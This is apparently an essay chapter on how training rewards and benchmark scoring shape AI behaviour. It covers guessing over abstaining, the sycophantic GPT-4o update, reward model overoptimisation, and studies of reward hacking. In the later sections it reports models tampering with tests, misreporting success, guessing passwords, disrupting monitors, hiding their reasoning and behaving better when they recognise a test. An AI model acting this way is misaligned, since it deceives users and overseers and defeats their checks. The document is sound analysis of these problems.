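A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will often write false ones. For arbitrary facts like these, the share that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. If a model is right with probability $p$ and loses $L$ points for an error, its expected score for answering is

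$$p - L(1-p)$$

Saying "I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$:

| Points off for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know." Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses and gets eight of them right. The guesser scores higher on accuracy, 68 to 60, but would score lower, 36 to 60, if each wrong answer lost a point.

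Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination wouldn't help much if the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They propose penalizing wrong answers in the main tests and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

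### Changing the reward in training

Benchmarks mainly affect models indirectly, because developers use them to decide which methods and versions to keep. A benchmark affects a model directly when developers also use its scoring rule as the reward in training, so experiments that vary the reward give better evidence of cause and effect.

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards for reinforcement learning. Both give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but "I don't know" earns −1 under the first and 0 under the second. Training with the first reward quickly reduced the share of "I don't know" answers to almost zero, while training with the second kept it at a meaningful level.

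GRPO, the training method described earlier, shows how this works. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, giving two correct answers, three wrong ones and three "I don't know" replies. The updates are then proportional to these advantages:

| Attempt | "I don't know" scored as an error | "I don't know" scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.16 |
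| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.12 |

Scoring "I don't know" as zero instead of as an error makes training strengthen a reply that it previously weakened. It also lets the model learn from questions it never gets right. Every attempt at these questions earns the same score if "I don't know" counts as an error, so the model learns nothing from them. With the new score, the model learns to stop guessing, because "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer.

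*KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 caused what it calls abstention collapse. If a model usually gets a question wrong, "I don't know" scores above average, so training favours that response. Once the model says "I don't know" on every attempt, it stops learning from that question, even if it could eventually have learned to answer it.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward that looks even more likely to cause this. It gives 1 for a correct answer or for openly expressing uncertainty, and 0 for an error. A model that only maximized this reward would never answer anything. But after this training, the small model Qwen3-8B said it didn't know on 55.2% of questions in one test and 27.5% in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the easiest way to raise the reward without changing the model much is to keep the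 answers the model is confident about. So the result depended on the starting model and how far training moved away from it, as well as on the criterion.

### Have tests and models changed since?

Some newer tests penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives a wrong answer a lower score than an admission of not knowing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, takes off four points for each error, so answering raises a system's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%. The systems are not told about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how they behave as sold.

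But the main tests have changed little. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) still found that the vast majority of popular tests mark answers only as right or wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four well-known benchmarks for the same reason, though all four date from 2021 or earlier.

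Models can be made more cautious. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers 26% of the time, compared with 75% for the earlier o4-mini. But o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, so a developer choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the model that made almost three times as many errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models differ in other ways. InfoQ (2025) also reports that a reader on the Hacker News forum pointed out that GPT-5-mini kept its error rate down by answering "I don't know" more than half the time, and said nobody would use such a product. If the reader is right, the market also favors models that guess.

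In the later paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The models said "I don't know" more often when the question stated a higher penalty for wrong answers, but not often enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The team then tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree. This lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy. But when the questions stated how they would be marked, the remedy, slightly adapted for the case with no penalty, raised every model's score at every penalty. Whether the remedy looks like an improvement therefore depends on how the test marks errors.

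Newer models can still combine high accuracy with frequent wrong guesses. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten instead of declining to answer. On these figures, it got more than a third of all the questions wrong.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

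On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

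A small change in weights can be enough to reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w$$

which happens once $w$ exceeds about 0.29. At 25%, training strengthens honesty, and at 35%, it strengthens flattery. A developer who looked only at each signal separately would not see this coming.

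OpenAI also checked the model before releasing it. The model did well on automatic tests, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who give flattery a thumbs-up are also likely to prefer the flattering version in a trial.

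By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company has since committed to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

The case is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments with rewards for "I don't know", because the update combined several changes, including to the model's memory and training data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But it is a useful example of a large developer choosing a criterion that seemed reasonable, checking the result and still releasing a system it didn't want.

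### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied audience approval in a more controlled setting. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. The model wrote two versions of each item. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different background, explained their reactions and picked a version. The model then trained on the version the majority picked. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

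El and Zou tested the trained models on new items, against the models they had started from. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins above 50%, in percentage points | Harm measured | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
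| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons, which covered both training methods and five kinds of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

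The results are less alarming than the percentages in the paper's abstract suggest. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but from a low starting point. Assuming one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of pitches in which Qwen misrepresented the product rose only from about 9 to 13. El and Zou repeated the automatic check three times, which shows that the checker is consistent but not that another training run would have the same effect.

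It is also unclear how much the deception helped. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, its largest relative increase on that task, but it won only 0.08 percentage points more often than chance. With the same method, Llama's wins rose by 6.3 points while its misrepresentation rose by 6%. If false claims were the main way to win customers, one would expect Qwen to have gained more than Llama. Some of the harm may have come from learning a more emphatic style, or from the extra training itself.

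The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that training on approval can make a model less truthful, but much weaker evidence that a model must be less truthful to succeed. El and Zou point out that false advertising and disinformation usually harm the public, while the company that sends the messages benefits. As with the hens, a score for one participant leaves out the harm to everyone else.

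### Natural selection or breeding?

Companies choose what to reward in their AI systems, but competition limits their choices. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this competition will produce selfish AI, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whatever they are trying to do. The conditions for natural selection hold because AI systems vary, developers copy features of successful ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armies that give their systems more autonomy may beat more cautious rivals. Systems that gain influence, avoid replacement or deceive people could then spread more than others.

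Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that meeting the minimal conditions for natural selection isn't enough. Dogs and wheat also vary, reproduce and differ in success, but people decide which ones to breed. Breeders can select for obedience and against aggression, and AI developers can do the same even in a fiercely competitive market, because customers want tools that do what they ask. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would become dangerous if they began reproducing and competing without human control.

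Eric Drexler emphasises that AI systems and animals are shaped by different selection pressures. Animals descend from ancestors that kept themselves alive and reproduced, so a drive to survive is basic to them. Developers keep and copy a translation system because it translates well, whether or not it has a drive to survive. That removes one reason to expect such a drive in AI systems, though training them for long and difficult tasks might still create something similar.

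Muir's results with hens suggest that breeding is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich imply. The breeders had full control and wanted more eggs, but selecting individual birds gave them hens that killed each other. They solved most of the problem within a few generations by adopting a better selection rule, which wild animals competing for food could not have done. Control makes it possible to correct a bad criterion, but someone must first notice the harm and be willing to accept the drawbacks of correcting it.

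Hendrycks doubts that willingness. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, which counts against the strongest version of his argument. But the fault was obvious and embarrassing, and the previous version was ready to use. A company would have less reason to act on a fault that pleased customers and harmed other people, and a company that acted alone might lose business to its rivals. Rules that apply to all competitors could remove that disadvantage.

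### When AI systems design their successors

Control becomes harder if AI systems design the next generation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a case between breeding and natural selection. Each AI system is a program that proposes successors, with probabilities set by its own code. People can't choose what it proposes, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. The amount of program $n$ in the next generation is

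$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

where $y_m$ is the amount of program $m$, $f_m$ is its fitness, and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that it proposes $n$ as a successor. Mutations in DNA are small and can be reversed, but an AI system might design something completely different from itself. Harris therefore treats the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which a lineage never returns to an earlier program.

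Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose. A program that succeeds now may also fall behind later. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three, B's is larger by four to three, and it doubles each generation after that. Lasting success therefore depends on a lineage's long-run growth rate, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine described earlier also tries to estimate when it scores an agent by its descendants.

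Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of proposing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

Suppose $\eta$ is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Locked copies of the best programs double every generation. At least a tenth of the successors of unlocked programs are locked copies, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Low-scoring locked copies also multiply more slowly than the best ones, so almost all the computing power eventually goes to locked programs with near-maximum fitness. The drawback of the guarantee is therefore that the share of computing power going to new designs shrinks towards zero.

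A weaker condition requires only that each program has a 10% chance of proposing a successor at least as good as itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least a tenth of the highest reachable value, but fitness can rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population, even with locked copies. New programs can be so successful that they outnumber all earlier ones, and many of their own successors may be failures.

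High fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. If usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and has a lower limit, average usefulness settles at the usefulness of a program with maximum fitness. But if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for such programs to become rare.

### When selection favours deceiving the evaluators

Harris then divides fitness into two parts:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

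where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the people who allocate the computing power. In this version, deception makes a program no better or worse at designing capable successors, and the two parts evolve independently. Under the conditions that make fitness approach its maximum, both parts must then reach their own maximum, because a shortfall in either one would leave the total too low.

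For example, suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable and honest program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 12. If both pass on their traits unchanged, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive lineage is about 95 times as large as the honest one after 25 generations. The evaluators would see capability improving throughout, and they could not tell from their ratings alone that part of the score was false.

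Selection would reverse if deception lowered fitness on average. If an undetected deception adds 2 and a detected one subtracts 30, deception lowers fitness on average once evaluators catch more than one in 16. Taking points off for wrong answers works the same way. Evaluators therefore have a reason to punish deception heavily, but doing so also favours programs that are harder to catch, so a detection rate that is high enough at first may not stay that way.

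Harris instead suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on well-defined tasks, rather than by human judgement. A program then couldn't gain fitness by persuading a person that it was useful. He acknowledges that it could still find unintended ways to score well, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Evidence from language models suggests that removing people from the scoring isn't enough if the score still doesn't penalize errors. Many of the tests that encourage confident guessing compare answers with a fixed key, without human judgement. Although these tests don't select for deceiving the examiner, they select for bluffing, which misleads people once the model is in use. Removing people from the scoring also limits selection to work that a program can check.

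The model leaves out several things that could make the outcome better or worse. Its programs can't communicate, form alliances, combine their code or adapt to what people do. Capability and deception may also be linked, since a more capable system could be better at both doing the work and faking it. People would then find deception hardest to detect in the systems they most wanted to keep.

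## What happens when the score and the goal come apart?

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In AI, the measure is a proxy such as a test result or a reward model's score, and training turns it into a target. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes an early system that steered a boat in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing a virtual race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

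The damage depends on the kind of errors in the score and how strongly the process selects. In mild cases, a high score only overstates how good a candidate is, but in bad cases, stronger selection makes the results worse.

### How much of a high score is error?

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value on the goal plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and the same spread. A candidate that scores 4 probably had some merit and some luck. Since merit and luck vary equally, the best guess is half of each, so its expected value on the goal is only 2. More generally, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this setting becomes

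$$E[\text{goal} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \times \frac{V_g}{V_g + V_e}$$

where $V_g$ is the variance of the goal and $V_e$ the variance of the error. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected value of 1. The breeder's equation works the same way. Heritability is the fraction on the right, and the extra eggs a hen lays because of better feed are the error.

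Selection still helps in this case. If both variances are 1, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6 on the score and about 2.3 on the goal. Selecting directly on the goal would give 3.2. Testing more candidates always improves the expected result on the goal, but only by half as much as it raises the expected top score. If all errors were like this, developers would have to discount high scores but would never have a reason to select less strongly.

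### When huge errors are not rare enough

Human height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has heavy tails, because people with thousands of times the average are uncommon but not extremely rare. If the errors in a score are distributed like wealth, the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

To see this, let the goal follow the same bell curve as before, but let every error be at least 1 and exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. The average value of the selected candidates is then:

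| Candidates selected | Average on the goal, bell-curve errors | Average on the goal, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Score of at least 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Score of at least 30 | 15 | 0.1 |

With bell-curve errors, a score of 30 requires both an excellent candidate and a large error. With heavy-tailed errors, it nearly always comes from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are independent of the goal and have sufficiently heavier tails than the goal does, extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and the goal has no upper limit, stronger selection can raise the goal's value indefinitely.

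Developers who train on a reward model usually try to limit the effect of its errors by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's outputs differ from the starting model's. Picking the best of $n$ answers produces a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 for the better of two and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues show that a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model can fail when the scorer's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and a fault in the scorer gives that answer a million points. Raising its frequency to once in a thousand adds 1,000 points to the average score, even if the other answers don't improve, but adds only about 0.013 to the KL divergence.

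Reward models don't seem to make errors this extreme. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 and its average reward by less than 0.03. But the reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they think is probably false in practice.

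### Random error and exploitation

A pass-or-fail check can't make an enormous error, because no score exceeds 1. It can still become useless if the candidates adapt to its mistakes. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes 1% of the faulty programs a model writes without regard to the tests. If the model learns which faults the tests miss, it could get all of its faulty programs through.

A model can learn to cheat without intending to, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour passes the test. GRPO gives rare successes the most weight, so it can reinforce cheating most strongly on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

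Recent models sometimes appear to know that they are gaming the score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task, even though they showed awareness that users wouldn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. A model that can recognise one weakness in the scoring can look for others, so past error rates are a poor guide to future ones.

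### Pushing a reward model too hard

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of what happens as selection on a reward model gets stronger. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model, either by picking the best of $n$ answers or by reinforcement learning.

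The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from picking the best of $n$ answers peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

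Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality held up longer. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because expected quality would still rise with the score.

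Their experiment leaves out two problems. It defined the goal as the gold score, so it could not capture the difference between what raters prefer and what people really want, the difference that allowed GPT-4o to become flattering. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

### What later work has added

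True quality can rise and then fall during training even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

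Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. If $K$ is too small, the model can't make full use of the data. If it is much larger than $\ln M$, further optimisation can't bring real improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

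The formula implies that preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A hundredfold increase in data justifies raising the limit on KL divergence by about 4.6.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and trained smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of $\ln M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward model, plain $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. In the experiments, the researchers picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one, and no people judged the answers. The theory also treats selection as a choice among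 answers of random quality, so we can conclude little from it about models that look for ways around the check.

### How often do leading models cheat?

Published rates of cheating range from less than 0.1% to more than 90%, mostly because they measure different things. One of the lowest comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On a large family of coding tasks used in training, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's attempts involved cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. On tasks shared by several recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to cheat in 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end.

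Computer-use tasks went less well, because a full desktop offers many more ways to cheat. Some tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded the model for guessing one. After finding this, Anthropic checked all of its computer-use environments and found that about half either encouraged hacking or made it possible. On new tasks designed to test for the problem, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time.

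Models cheat more often on difficult or impossible tasks, where cheating may be the only way to score. *Reward Hacking* reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems in Anthropic's tests, and on 20% when its instructions forbade it. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Rogero recounts that METR also found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test.

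Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably reduce cheating. In METR's 2025 tests, a model cheated in 80% of attempts without such an instruction. It cheated in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and in 70% when asked not to "reward hack".

Cheating at this rate distorts the measurements that developers and forecasters rely on. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. An auditing model classified 63% of the successes as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. If that is right, the model solved only about 30 percentage points of a reported 80% score independently, though it might have solved some of the other problems without looking them up. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its time-horizon tasks than any public model it had tested in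 the same set-up. METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's ability.

These are tests, and most work gives a model less reason to cheat. But Rogero also cites a study in which Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

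### Can cheating on code lead to worse behaviour elsewhere?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in situations that had nothing to do with code. This is more worrying than if the models had learned only a trick for passing tests.

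The researchers first told the models about ways to cheat. Some models got this information from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, and others got it from their prompts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the hacks worked. Finally, they ran six tests for misalignment, including tests of whether the models would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

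According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat also deceived, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research much more often. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better.

Training on human feedback made the models behave well in conversations like those the raters saw, but the problem remained in other kinds of work. A developer that tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed it.

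Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained on programming-contest problems and added a control group, which had the same training with the hacks disabled. These are some of the results for models that learned to cheat:

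| Model | How it learned of the hacks | Misaligned, average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
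| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

Cheating was easy to produce. In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them, yet all four models learned to use them in most runs. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The first Olmo 7B run had the worst result, but the test about framing a colleague accounted for more than four fifths of the total. That model's control version had also drifted towards misalignment, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from cheating. The evidence was clearer for Olmo 32B, which was significantly more misaligned than its control. In a version that combined documents with prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became significantly *less* misaligned than its control.

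Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models more misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such effect in theirs. So in some open models, part of the change may come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

The two studies show that cheating can spread into other bad behaviour, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and its training. The weaker results in the open models count against treating Anthropic's finding as a general law. They don't show that it was a fluke, because the open models were smaller than leading ones.

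Anthropic's computer-use training offers an example closer to everyday development. Mythos 5.1's password guessing in training carried over to other computer-use tasks, where it guessed every time it faced a login screen and had no password. Every other Claude model Anthropic tested did the same, so the comparison can't show how much of the habit came from this training run.

### Which remedies work, and for how long?

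The most direct remedy is a better check. Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking. But developers have to find every serious weakness, because a model needs only one. Suppose a task has 20 weaknesses that the model could exploit, and an audit has a 99% chance of finding and fixing each. The chance that the audit fixes all 20 is 82%. If a stronger model could exploit 200, the chance of fixing them all falls to 13%.

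Anthropic tested its computer-use environments with older models, which couldn't find some of the hacks its new model found. It has since given weaker models more compute and better instructions, which helped them find more of these hacks, so an auditor doesn't have to be as capable as the model that will use the environments. Blocking one method can also lead an agent to try another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, its agents tried to get the same result with different commands.

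As training changes the kinds of answers a model gives, developers can collect new human ratings and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with new ratings, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gain from reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise the gain from 5.4 to 8.2. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which is harder to achieve if people struggle to judge the answers.

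Using several criteria helps if their errors differ. The candidate that scored 4 in the earlier example had an expected value of 2. If that 4 were the average of four scorers with independent errors, the expected value would be 3.2. If all four made the same errors, it would still be 2. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share many errors, and a capable model could learn to exploit them. Reading a model's written reasoning adds a different kind of evidence, since models often mention their hacks there. But Rogero cites research in which training against such a monitor led models to hide their reasoning and continue hacking.

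Developers can use a held-out test, which they keep out of training, to detect when the training score has stopped tracking the goal. The test loses reliability slowly if they use it only to choose between finished versions, because each choice passes on very little information about the test. The greater threat is a model that recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran tests designed to elicit cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a sentence that identified it as a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

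peralice calls these results very tentative, and a single artificial environment can't show how the model behaves in ordinary work. But Anthropic's own audits point the same way. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being in a test seemed to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse. If models behave best when they recognise a test, a low rate of cheating could partly reflect how recognisable the tests are.

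Stopping early works well against the gradual decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as ending training sooner. But finding where quality peaks requires an independent measure of the goal, and stopping there gives up any further real gains. Early stopping also offers less protection against hacks that a model can learn while changing little else. Golechha and colleagues tried three settings for the KL penalty, including none, and most models learned to cheat under all of them. The strongest penalty also made models more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, which would make monitoring harder.

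All this supports the argument that every remedy works less well on more capable systems, because they can find more flaws, recognise more tests and conceal more. It is less clear whether they cheat more. Rogero reports that two comparisons found more cheating among stronger models, though each had one developer's models as an exception. A third comparison found less. A stronger model can solve more tasks without cheating, so it has less need to cheat on any given task. But developers also give stronger models harder work, and another study found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

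Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that developers can keep up as models become more capable. The share of training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done fell from about 0.45% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for the much more capable Fable 5, although the mix of tasks also changed. Rewarded cheating was lowest in Mythos 5.1. However, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked for rewarded cheating, and any hack it missed would have counted as an honest success.

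## Does the criterion decide what a system is trying to do?

A selection criterion scores only a system's behaviour, so it can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Humans, for example, ended up wanting sex and love rather than as many descendants as possible, which is why many use contraception.

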